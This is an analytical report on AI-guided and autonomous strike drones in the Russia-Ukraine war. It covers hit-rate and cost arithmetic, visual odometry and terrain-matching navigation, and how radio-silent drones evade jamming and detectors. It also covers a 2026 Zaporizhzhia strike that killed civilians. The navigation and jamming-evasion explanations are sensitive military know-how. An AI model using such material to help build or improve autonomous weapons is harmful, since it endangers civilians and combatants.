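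The study's figures are also inconsistent. CSIS describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but going from 15 to 75 percent, the middle of each range, is a fivefold one. Elsewhere, CSIS writes that one or two drones do the work of eight or nine, which implies a starting rate of about 11 to 12 percent. It also puts skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent without guidance, so 70 to 80 percent would roughly double their rate.

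A bigger problem is that CSIS does not define what it counts as an attempt. A drone must reach lock-on and then hit, so the success rate per launch is the product of the rates for those two steps. If half the drones reach lock-on and 75 percent of those hit, an operator who counts from lock-on will report 75 percent, and one who counts from launch will report about 38 percent. The estimate of 70 to 80 percent is plausible as a rate for drones that reach lock-on. As a rate for all launches, it would mean that the modules had nearly eliminated every other cause of failure, including faulty charges.

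### The September 2026 trial

Ukraine's defence ministry has since tested the second rate directly, in a September 2026 trial with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Seven companies flew the same mission. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The drones were multirotors of more than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kilograms. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

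This is the best evidence so far, because one organisation that was not selling anything set the same task for every maker and announced the pass mark. It is still a small test. If a system hits with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least two hits in three is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The formula gives the following:

- A system that hits 15 percent of the time, like an ordinary FPV drone, passes about 6 percent of the time.
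- One that hits 50 percent of the time passes half the time.
- One that hits 75 percent of the time passes about 84 percent of the time.

Six of the seven teams passed, or 86 percent, as one would expect if their systems hit about three times in four, in line with the CSIS figure. But seven teams are too few for a precise estimate of the hit rate. If every system had a true hit rate of only 50 percent, six or more of the seven would still pass about one time in 16. The number of hits each team scored would allow a more precise estimate, but the ministry published only the passes.

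The test was also easier than combat. The ministry's description includes no jamming, decoys, camouflage nets or other vehicles. Decoys have fooled guided weapons in this war. Nobody tried to stop the drones during the 2-kilometre flight, so the trial did not measure how many drones reach lock-on at the front.

LB.ua, in *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), wrote that the drones had to acquire the target "independently", with the pilots letting go of the controller at that moment. It is unclear whether the software found the vehicle itself or only tracked one the pilot had selected. With a single vehicle on the range, both kinds of system would score about the same, but the difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to regulate such weapons. The ministry's position is that a human still makes the decision to strike.

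### What has changed since June 2025

Fifteen months before the trial, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Its evidence on terminal guidance came largely from developers. One Ukrainian maker, who had been testing such drones for almost two years, called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones. Crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to a target, the software had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise anything at 500 metres. The head of another company said in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of next to the targets, so drones lost contact soon after launch, too early for lock-on.

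Some of the disagreement with CSIS is about terminology. The institute reserved "AI" for software that can identify and choose targets by itself, and classed lock-on as a narrower kind of machine learning. It also wrote that full autonomy had not arrived. But CSIS and the maker do differ on how well lock-on worked in the first half of 2025, and the maker's complaints are hard to reconcile with a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent. The CSIS interviewees may have counted only drones that achieved lock-on, while the maker also counted those that did not.

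In the September 2026 trial, six companies' systems followed a moving vehicle from 500 metres or more, which resolves two of the three complaints. The trial did not resolve the third, the difficulty of getting within range. The drones in the trial were also large and can carry a better camera than a 7-inch FPV drone, so the result may not transfer to the smallest and cheapest models.

Use has grown. In 2024 Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones, and CSIS could identify 10,000 of them, or half a percent, as having AI guidance. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The article's estimate of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" is too high. If half the drones hit three or four times as often and the rest hit as often as before, the whole fleet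 hits 2 to 2.5 times as often.

By 2025 about 20 brigades had the TFL-1, according to Velhan. LB.ua reported that by September 2026 more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones and soldiers could choose from 46 AI products on Brave1's online marketplace, though these include image stabilisers and recognition software as well as guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. By Axe's account, it spread across FPV drones from 2025 and longer-range "middle-strike" drones from 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, cites 130 strikes by such longer-range drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. The Institute for the Study of War has also changed its view. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*,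 George Barros, one of its directors, described the American-made Hornet drone as able to select its target independently.

The ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It gave no absolute figures, so the rise could be from 100 a month to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 50,000. The increase could also reflect more launches of guided drones as well as better accuracy. If guided drones were already hitting their targets a quarter of the time in January, even perfect accuracy by September would only have quadrupled the number of hits, and launches would have had to rise at least 2.5-fold to account for the rest.

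For the same reason, the tenfold rise is good evidence of wider use but not of better software. It also does not show that guided drones are now the norm. Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most front-line drones would have similar systems within six to nine months, or by June 2026. Three months later, the ministry was still writing that the technology "needs to be scaled up".

### What a hit costs

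A crew usually launches several drones for each one that hits, so the relevant figure is the cost per hit, which is the price of a drone divided by the hit rate. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* puts an FPV drone at around $400. At a hit rate of 15 percent, each hit costs about $2,670. Adding a $70 module raises the drone's price to $470, but if the hit rate triples to 45 percent, the cost per hit falls to about $1,040.

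The module lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than the price. It raises the price by 70 ÷ 400, or 17.5 percent, so a hit rate of 15 percent would have to rise above about 17.6 percent.

| Drone | Price | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | $400 | 15% | about $2,670 |
| With module, break-even point | $470 | 17.6% | about $2,670 |
| With module, hit rate doubles | $470 | 30% | about $1,570 |
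| With module, hit rate triples | $470 | 45% | about $1,040 |
| With module, middle of the CSIS range | $470 | 75% | about $630 |

The break-even point is so low that cheap modules would still save the army money even if Azhnyuk were wrong by a factor of several. The case for them looks weaker for a skilled crew. Jajcay's team spent about $500 per sortie and around $1,160 per success. With a $70 module, it would have needed a 49 percent success rate to break even, and Nemesis's "roughly half" is barely above that.

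These sums don't include the burden on the crew. At a 15 percent hit rate, a team flies nearly seven drones for each hit, and at 45 percent just over two. Every launch takes time, ties up a radio frequency that other teams are waiting for, and gives the enemy another chance to find the pilot. For an army short of trained people, fewer launches may be worth more than the $1,600 saved.

Prices also go above $400. Vyriy's drone with the TFL-1 built in cost $448, while the night-flying version of The Fourth Law's own drone costs 48,000 hryvnias, a little over $1,000, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. The night-flying version carries a thermal camera, which probably explains most of the difference.

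### Why a hit is not a kill

A tank hit on its thickest armour may still drive away. A good pilot with a clear picture can choose a weaker spot, but terminal guidance may not find one. The module may therefore add more hits than destroyed vehicles.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of hand-flown hits destroy the target but only 20 percent of guided hits do. If guidance tripled a crew's hit rate from 15 to 45 percent, the share of its drones that destroy a target would rise from 6 to 9 percent. The cost per destroyed target would fall from about $6,670 to about $5,220, a saving of a fifth instead of three fifths. The difference between hand-flown and guided hits is probably much smaller against a truck or a parked gun, because almost any hit is enough to destroy it.

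Published tallies rarely separate targets destroyed from targets hit. ArmyInform's *Over 4,200 targets in half a winter* (2026) combines the two in a single total for the Nemesis brigade. The tallies also don't make units comparable, and even Nemesis's own figures can't be compared with each other. Besides that total, half of the brigade's first 20 TFL-1 strikes succeeded, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Every third sortie results in a hit* (2026) gives a rate for its mid-range drones attacking air defences. The last two figures involve different targets, distances and aircraft, so they don't show that the module outperforms mid-range drones.

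The way missions are counted can change a success rate as much as technology does. Jajcay's rate falls sharply once it includes the missions the team turned down. Jamming also varies by sector, and crews may save new equipment for promising targets. Units have a reason to report success, since Ukraine rewards confirmed hits with "e-points" that they exchange for drones and other gear. Litnarovych reports that crews flying the new Vyriy drones earn extra points, each worth about $242 of equipment, more than three times the price of the module. Nobody has published a fair comparison, which would need one unit in one sector to fly drones with and without the module at the same kinds of target and count every launch.

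### The fibre-optic alternative

When machine vision disappointed both armies in 2024 and early 2025, they put their effort into fibre-optic drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Wire guidance is simple and decades old, which helped Russia produce the drones in quantity without waiting for better software. From mid-2024, Russia used them for precise strikes on armoured vehicles, and Ukrainian jamming could not stop them. In mid-2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up, and a Ukrainian company commander said its forces were concentrating on fibre.

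The cable is unaffected by jammers from the moment of launch, so the pilot, unlike one relying on the module, does not have to get the target on screen before the link fails. The pilot can also choose where to hit a tank and can call off the attack up to the last moment.

A fibre-optic drone costs about $800 if, as Jajcay estimated, it costs twice as much as a $400 radio drone. At that price, it has to hit 30 percent of the time to match the cost per hit of an unguided drone that hits 15 percent of the time. To match a drone with a $70 module that hits 45 percent of the time, it would have to hit about 77 percent of the time, slightly more than the 73 percent Jajcay's team might have reached without radio problems. On these rough figures, the module gives a lower cost per hit, but only if it triples the hit rate.

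Fibre-optic control and guidance modules both remain in use. Fibre suits a defended, valuable target within cable range, especially when the exact point of impact matters. Modules suit the much larger number of ordinary attacks, and crews can add them without changing how the drone flies. Only modules can later automate more of the pilot's work.

### Foreign orders

Western governments have bought modules in large batches. In July 2025 the German-American software company Auterion (2025) announced it would deliver 33,000 "strike kits" to Ukraine under a $50 million Pentagon contract. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said this was more than ten times what the company had supplied before. *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* (Militarnyi) cites a *Financial Times* report that delivery was due by the end of that year. The kit contains a small computer called Skynode,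 a camera and a radio, and can track moving targets up to 1 kilometre away.

Fifty million dollars for 33,000 kits is about $1,500 each, more than 20 times the price of a TFL-1. The contract may also cover support or other work, but if $1,500 is the price of the kit alone, a $400 drone fitted with one costs $1,900. Its hit rate would have to rise from 15 to 71 percent before each hit cost less than it does without a module. If the kit tripled the hit rate, each hit would cost about $4,220. That is still cheap compared with the vehicle destroyed, and the United States was paying. The kit also adds longer range and a radio. The Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly argues that unit price is not the only thing that matters in the case of the US Marine Corps, which chose two strike systems that cost much more than FPV drones. Yet an army that wants the most hits for a fixed sum would do better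 with the Ukrainian module, unless the expensive kit is far more accurate, and nobody has published a test comparing them.

In July 2026, Auterion and SkyFall, a Ukrainian drone maker, began delivering the next, larger order of 50,000 SkyFall Shrike FPV drones with Auterion's computer already on board (Auterion, 2026). Auterion named the sponsor only as a European NATO country. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who identified it as Germany, where the companies fit the computers to the drones. Auterion credits the Shrike with destroying a helicopter and other equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but that record comes from how pilots have flown the drone so far and is not evidence for the new guidance.

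The order for 50,000 drones is large for a single contract, but it is only about 1 percent of the FPV drones that Ukrainian companies were making each year by 2025. Foreign money is also funding larger aircraft. Janes reported in February 2026 that Auterion and the Ukrainian company Airlogix planned to build more than 5,000 medium-range drones a year in Germany.

On the Shrike, too, the operator picks the target. Auterion says a future software update will let the same drones operate as a swarm, coordinating their own movements, with no new hardware. A government that pays for 50,000 drones whose operators pick the targets is therefore also paying for the computers that later software will run on, and the delivery contract may be its last easy chance to set conditions on what that software does.

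## Finding the way by camera: longer-range strike drones on both sides

The guidance modules on Ukraine's FPV drones take over once the target is on the pilot's screen. A drone attacking a target 100 kilometres behind the front must first find its way there, and both armies jam the satellite signals it would normally use to navigate. The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, is a long-range attack drone. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026) cites a Ukrainian Air Force official who claimed that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half of the Gerans launched in some night attacks.

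Radio noise does not affect a camera. Software can navigate with one by measuring how the drone has moved since the last picture or by matching the ground below to stored pictures.

### Measuring movement

Engineers call the first method visual odometry, after the odometer that counts a car's kilometres. The software picks out small distinctive patches in one frame, such as the corner of a field, finds them in the next frame and measures how far they have shifted. If the camera points straight down, the distance flown between the two frames is:

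distance = height × shift in pixels ÷ focal length in pixels

At a height of 300 metres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20-pixel shift in the image means the drone has moved 6 metres. The software adds up thousands of these steps to estimate where the drone is.

The errors also add up. Random ones partly cancel out, but steady ones do not. If the height estimate is 10 percent too high, every estimated distance is 10 percent too long. A steady error of one degree in direction puts the drone about 1.7 kilometres to one side after 100 kilometres.

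On KITTI, a public benchmark that researchers recorded from a car, the best methods using a pair of cameras drift by less than 1 percent of the distance travelled. The test averages errors over stretches of only 100 to 800 metres, in daylight, with buildings and trees close by. A drone high over farmland has a harder task, but even at 1 percent it would be a kilometre off after 100 kilometres, which is close enough to find a town but not a particular building in it.

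In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026) reported that Russian engineers had built a "Martian" navigation system for drones that works from video, without satellites or a radio link. The technology site CNews (2026) explained that the name refers to visual odometry, the method the system relies on, which NASA used on Mars. The comparison is fair in principle, since Mars has no navigation satellites, but a Mars rover covers a few hundred metres in a day at most, so its success doesn't show how much position error would build up over a 200-kilometre flight.

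### Matching the ground to a stored picture

The second method guided the Tomahawk missile. A match gives a position directly, so its error does not depend on how far the drone has flown, and it resets the error from odometry. A drone that drifts by 1 percent of the distance flown and gets a good match every 10 kilometres is never more than about 100 metres off, plus the error of the match.

Odometry helps matching in return by narrowing the area of the map that the software has to search. If the drone could be anywhere within a kilometre of its estimated position, instead of within 100 metres, the software has 100 times as much ground to search and more places that look alike. The next match therefore gets harder the farther a drone flies without one.

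A wrong match can be worse than drift because it makes the estimated position jump to another place. The Tomahawk's two-out-of-three check guarded against this.

The conditions that defeat the two methods overlap only in part.

| Condition | Measuring movement | Matching to stored pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Night | An ordinary camera sees little to follow; a thermal camera helps | A thermal picture looks unlike a daytime photograph |
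| Fresh snow | Blank fields have no patches to follow | Snow hides the edges that the stored picture shows |
| Cloud below the drone | No view, and the error grows until the ground reappears | No view, but one match after the cloud corrects the error |
| Open water | The waves move, which corrupts the measurement | Nothing to match until a coast comes into view |
| Changed ground, such as harvested fields or ruins | Almost no effect, because the pictures are a fraction of a second apart | No match, or a wrong one |

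A long-range drone would ideally use both, with motion sensors to cover the gaps. The accounts of the military drones below give ranges and payloads but not navigation errors, so it is unclear how close these drones come to the 1 percent in the example.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the best-supported case of a fully autonomous drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) judges that, with the V2U, Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but not the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. In combat, V2Us flew where jamming cut off outside signals, chose targets on their own and worked in groups, using visual markings to coordinate.

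Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes the V2U differently, identifying its computer as a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin and listing a two-way link over LTE, the mobile phone network. If the drone has such a link, an operator might be able to view its camera feed and intervene.

The two accounts may describe different production batches. The link may also carry only position reports, which is what Ukrainian analysts thought the first modem on a Geran was for. It works only where the drone's SIM card can connect to a phone mast, so a V2U designed for jammed areas would sometimes have to operate without it. CSIS's evidence is still stronger, because if the parts for operator control are missing, nobody could have steered that drone, whereas a modem on another drone does not show that anybody steered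 it.

How a drone behaves in flight is weaker evidence, as CSIS shows with another Russian weapon, the Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero. ZALA says the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, and one Lancet operator described an AI feature, "Ira", he can switch on for the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike on a naval drone thought the flight path looked as if a person was steering. The same caution applies to any V2U known only from video.

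The V2U has a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and carries up to 3.5 kilograms, according to Militarnyi. Its range is probably tens of kilometres. The first version of the Molniya, a simple foam and plywood drone that carries several kilograms, has a range of 30 to 40 kilometres, according to CSIS.

Kostiuk and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI in this war mainly assists people, who keep control over lethal decisions. CSIS published its finding on the V2U two months later, and both can be right if the V2U is an exception. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that such drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, though hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

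### Gerans with cameras

Russia first used the Geran-2 in Ukraine in September 2022. It had a wingspan of 2.5 metres, carried a warhead of about 54 kilograms over hundreds of kilometres and navigated by satellite, with motion sensors to keep it near its route when the signal failed. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* objects to calling it a loitering munition, because it had no camera or link to an operator. It flew to a position entered before launch.

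Russia first responded to jamming by improving the Geran's satellite antenna. *From Shahed to Geran* reports that an antenna with four elements can resist three sources of interference and one with eight can resist seven. The Geran's antenna went from four elements to 16 between 2023 and 2025. Russia also worked on communications. In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. By mid-2025 almost all Gerans carried a unit with a Raspberry Pi computer and two modems. That summer Russia began adding mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals for the others, and by early 2026 every Geran series had them. An operator can now watch live video from a Geran deep inside Ukraine and redirect the drone to a different target.

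Whether a Geran with a camera can steer itself depends on the computer connected to the camera. Militarnyi reports that Ukrainian specialists found a Geran-2 with a camera and a Jetson Orin computer in June 2025. It says the computer compares the camera's images with preloaded models, either to guide the drone in the last stretch or to select a target. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* treats the same kind of find as a sign of experiments with visual navigation or target recognition, not of mastery. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* adds that the parts were probably Iranian and that Russia had only assembled them.

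CEPA's interpretation fits the 2025 drone better, because investigators cannot determine from the board alone what the drone did. To determine that, they would need the software or a strike that no operator could have steered.

The evidence is stronger for the newer jet-powered models, introduced in 2026. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN report that the Geran-4 and Geran-5 use a visual navigation module called Susanin, built around a small civilian computer. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) lists a Chinese camera, the Honpho TS130C-01, among the parts taken from a Geran-4. CSIS says this camera has thermal imaging, a laser rangefinder that works to about three kilometres and built-in computer vision. A buyer can therefore get tracking software with the camera instead of developing it.

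Besides cameras, Russia has begun to install a radar seeker on the Geran-2, according to the same Ukrainian announcement. The seeker homes in on emissions from Ukrainian air-defence radars.

### Ukraine's middle-strike drones

Ukrainians call attacks at ranges between those of FPV drones and long-range weapons "middle strikes". Alexander Kots, a Russian war correspondent quoted in *Военкор Коц рассказал, какие дроны ВС РФ могут соперничать с Hornet* (Карпенко, 2026), a report for the state outlet Vesti, puts the band at 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. He says it contains the depots, command posts, communications hubs, air defences and supply routes that the front depends on most.

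The best-known drone in this class is the Hornet, which Axe identifies as a product of the company Swift Beat. StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026) gives it a two-metre wingspan, a 5-kilogram payload, a cruising speed of 99 kilometres an hour and a range of 150 kilometres. A Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *ВСУ массированно запускают милдстрайк Hornet по россиянам* (2026), puts the range at about 200 kilometres. Stanovych (2026), in *A Ukrainian Hornet drone hit a Russian radar*, describes a confirmed hit 120 kilometres behind the front, within both range figures, on what was likely a Nebo-M, a radar worth $100 million.

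According to accounts from both sides, software steers the Hornet at the end of its flight. StrategyPage lists AI target recognition and terminal guidance, and the Russian correspondent Kots writes that Hornets can lock on to a target by themselves in the last kilometres. Kots may have reasons to exaggerate an enemy weapon, but he could have blamed pilots for the damage instead, so his account is some evidence of autonomous guidance.

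Less is known about how the Hornet navigates the rest of its flight. StrategyPage says only that its navigation resists jamming, which could mean a camera or just a better antenna. Trench Art reported that some of the best Ukrainian medium-range drones use camera matching as a backup, but did not link this to the Hornet. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War described the Hornet as able to select a target independently. Korshak (2026), discussing the Hornet and other drones in the campaign in *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia*, writes that, as always in aviation, "it comes down to the pilots". Both accounts could be right, since a drone that can select a target may still fly most missions with a person choosing it.

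Kots also says that the Baton, another fixed-wing drone, locks on to targets by itself. The Ukrainian industry association that presented the Baton in late August gives its range as 90 kilometres, according to *Ukraine has wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads* (Mukhina, 2026). Kots wrote in early July, so the Baton was probably in combat weeks before its public launch.

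| Drone | Stated range | Navigation without satellites or a pilot | Automatic steering at the end | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2U | Probably tens of kilometres | Yes | Yes, and it probably picks the target | Ukrainian examination of captured drones |
| Geran-2 with Jetson (2025) | Hundreds of kilometres | Possible | Possible | Parts found in wreckage |
| Geran-4 | Not given | Yes, by camera | Possible | Parts found, and a Ukrainian investigation |
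| Hornet | 150 to 200 kilometres | Jam-resistant, method not stated | Yes | Ukrainian, Russian and American accounts |
| Baton | 90 kilometres | Not stated | Yes, by a Russian account | Industry association and a Russian correspondent |

### What changed behind the front in 2026

Axe argues that middle-strike drones with AI targeting may prove decisive for Ukraine. In the spring of 2026, they began relentlessly hitting supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Axe is claiming both that Ukraine could now hit targets it could not hit before and that onboard vision was the reason.

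The first part holds up well for vehicles. Armies could already hit a bridge or a depot at that distance with a missile or a pre-programmed drone, but a moving truck is harder to hit. A Hornet needs about 73 minutes to fly 120 kilometres, and in that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 73 kilometres. The coordinates entered at launch are then out of date, so a person or a program has to find the truck at the end of the flight.

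Counts of such hits are high and rising. RSIS cited 130 strikes by medium-range drones on supply vehicles in May. *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare* (Axe, 2026) reports 630 hits on Russian trucks in August and 770 in September, the most of any month in the year. It is unclear whether the May figure counts the same thing, but the August and September figures come from one series and show a 22 percent rise. Hits rose even though the trucks now travelled in convoys with their own air defence. This does not mean those defences failed, since Ukraine may have launched more drones.

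Other totals are harder to use. Korshak (2026), in *Ukrainian Drones are Striking Tankers and Torching Trucks in Crimea*, reports "thousands of blown-up semis", burning tankers, fuel rationing and towns without power for days after two weeks of attacks in July. If the record month had 770 truck hits, thousands in two weeks cannot be right unless the two figures count different things. Mukhina's headline figure of more than 100,000 vehicles must cover a much longer period or other weapons, because reaching that total at September's rate would take almost 11 years.

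Official totals have the same problem. In June the Ukrainian weekly Tyzhden (2026) reported more than 1,000 confirmed middle strikes over the previous year, on roads, depots, bridges, railways and air defences. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Records 11,000+ Deep Strikes in September* gives the Ukrainian government's figure of more than 11,000 for a single month. Some of the increase is real growth, but a monthly total about ten times the earlier yearly one suggests that the second count includes strikes that nobody confirmed from images, or a wider range of weapons. One of the September strikes hit an air-defence system 552 kilometres away, far beyond a Hornet's range.

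Hit rates are just as uncertain. Радіо Свобода's *86% БпЛА долітають до цілі* says in its headline that 86 percent of drones reach the target, but its reporters watched one operation by one Ukrainian unit, and a drone that reaches its target can still miss. 24 Канал's figures allow a rough check. It reports that more than 10,000 Hornets were launched in three months, or about 3,300 a month. Even if Hornets had made all 630 truck hits in August, only about 19 percent of a month's launches would have hit a truck. The rest would have attacked something else, missed or never arrived.

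The second part of the claim, that onboard vision made the difference, is only partly right. A live link also lets an operator hit moving targets, as Russia has shown with its mesh radios. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN say onboard recognition matters most to an army without a satellite network like Starlink or a dense chain of relays, because it lets that army attack moving targets without either. Ukraine's middle-strike campaign seems to use both, with a link for the search and software for the last stretch. Without the software, fewer drones would probably have hit, but Ukraine could still have attacked the roads.

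Russia does the same to Ukraine. Kots names three Russian drones that strike at this range, including the Lancet and the Italmas, which flies more than 200 kilometres. Citing Ukrainian officials, he claims that more than 150 petrol stations and about 100 fuel trucks burned in one month. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reported in September that medium-range drones remained effective on some of the most intense parts of the front, including around Sloviansk.

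An analyst whom Axe quotes expects winter to make it harder for Russia to supply Crimea. But the first winter will also be a harder test for the cameras, because both kinds of visual navigation work worst in snow, under low cloud and during long nights.

### Against the price of a cruise missile

Cruise missiles have found distant targets by camera since the 1980s, but they cost much more than strike drones. StrategyPage's *Russian Drone Developers Surge Ahead* puts most Russian missiles at one to two million dollars. Russia paid about $200,000 for each imported Geran-2 drone and now makes them for about $35,000, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), which takes the second figure from CSIS. At the lower price, 29 to 57 drones cost the same as one missile.

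A Tomahawk's warhead weighs about 450 kilograms and a standard Geran-2's about 50. Per kilogram of warhead, the Geran costs $700 and a missile with a Tomahawk-sized warhead costs $2,200 to $4,400, so the Geran's price advantage shrinks to a factor of three to six.

Losses further reduce the drones' cost advantage over missiles. *From Shahed to Geran* puts Ukraine's interception rate for Gerans at 77 percent in February 2024 and 97 percent that May. At $35,000 per drone, each one that got through would have cost Russia about $150,000 in February and almost $1.2 million in May, as much as a missile. Defenders shoot down missiles too, so this comparison is too favorable to missiles. Still, cheap drones save money only if enough of them get through, which is why Russia kept changing the Geran's navigation.

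Small drones like the Hornet are suited to smaller targets. It would take ninety Hornets, each with a 5-kilogram charge, to carry one Tomahawk's 450-kilogram payload, and no number of these charges can do the damage to a bridge that one large warhead can. But destroying a truck or a radar does not take 450 kilograms, and a million-dollar missile is too expensive to use on a truck. 24 Канал describes the Hornet as several times cheaper than a Lancet. Kostiuk and colleagues similarly conclude from Ukraine's deep strikes that a few expensive missiles do the decisive damage while many cheaper weapons keep up the pressure.

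At $399, Nvidia's current price for an Orin Nano kit, the computer would add about 1 percent to the cost of a Geran. In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence found a board from the same family, a Jetson Orin, in a new Russian air-launched cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, and said this "may indicate" the use of AI. Software written for such boards can also move from one weapon to another. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN report that the Susanin module already flies on the Molniya as well as on the jet-powered Gerans.

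## Zaporizhzhia, July 2026: a drone said to have picked its own target

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, the type of cheap Russian drone that now carries the Susanin module, exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a large city near the front in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. On 24 August *The New York Times* published an investigation, based on Ukrainian examinations of wreckage, which concluded that nobody had been steering the drone and that software had chosen its target. It is the most detailed published account of a fatal strike of this kind.

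There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence about what its software chose on that flight. No outside body has published its own examination.

### The morning of 6 July

Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Ivan Fedorov, the regional governor, said a drone had hit the grounds of one station and damaged cars, RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported. That evening the State Emergency Service reported two dead, a woman of 18 and a man of 41, and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. Five of the injured were in hospital, according to the news site Glavnoe (2026).

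The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Karpii was not in the first count and may have been among the injured.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises investigators' reconstruction of the final approach. People launched the drone towards the station, and its onboard software chose the exact point to hit. Before reaching its supposed target, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

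This differs from the governor's account, in which a drone hit the station's grounds. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the investigation, describes a group of about six drones, and says some of the AI-equipped ones exploded while others fell without detonating. Both accounts may be right, since the damage at the station and the deaths by the wall may have come from different drones.

Russia had been attacking petrol stations for months. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, recorded attacks on logistics sites, including petrol stations, in Dnipro and Zaporizhzhia on four days between 30 April and 5 May. The attacks killed two people and injured 37. UNN reported that on 9 July, three days after the strike that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii, a drone set fire to another Zaporizhzhia petrol station, killing one person and injuring three.

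### A cheap drone without an antenna

According to CSIS, civilian engineers and volunteers developed the Molniya through rapid experiment, and the Russian state then paid to standardise and mass-produce it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia launches up to 10 a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction. At that rate, a group of six is more than half of a day's launches. Crews sometimes load a Molniya with an anti-tank mine or use it to carry FPV drones closer to their targets.

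The ordinary Molniya needs a pilot and a radio link. On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister and writes under the name "Flash", reported one with no control antenna. On 3 July, three days before the strike, he warned that Russia was using these drones "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, also quotes a warning to people on the ground that a drone detector "no longer saves you." Such detectors pick up radio signals, so they give no warning of a radio-silent drone, which also gets past jammers.

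On 7 July Beskrestnov described the drone in more detail on Ukrainian radio. It had no antenna, control channel or satellite navigation, and found its way using its camera, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). For recognition it usually ran YOLOv5, an older detector from the same public family as YOLO26.

He also said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 ordinary Molniyas a month. If that is right, putting a $399 Jetson kit on each would cost Russia about $12 million a month. An army at war can afford that, so obtaining 30,000 boards a month would probably be harder than paying for them.

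### Why investigators think nobody was steering

The Ukrainian case rests on several findings from the strike and from other Molniya drones that hit the city. Each finding rules out some explanations but not others.

| Finding | What it argues against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator, though the drones carried cameras | A pilot steering by radio | A drone flying to a preset point |
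| No radio signals from the group of about six | A pilot watching live video | A drone flying to a preset point |
| A Jetson Orin computer | A simple autopilot with no image processing | Use of the camera for navigation only |
| Terrain images stored on the computer | Reliance on satellite signals | What the drone did on arrival |
| Code listing the types of object to recognise and attack | A drone that only flies to coordinates | Which object, if any, the software picked on 6 July |

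Ukrainian officials also said the drones came in waves. That is weak evidence by itself, since Gerans with preset coordinates come in waves too.

A fibre-optic cable would explain the missing antenna and the radio silence. Beskrestnov says Russia is already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. But reports of the wreckage don't mention a spool or a cable.

The code is the most important finding, and the missing antenna makes it stronger evidence. Recognition software can be used just to draw boxes around objects for a pilot, but on a drone that cannot send pictures to anyone, a list of targets has little use except for steering.

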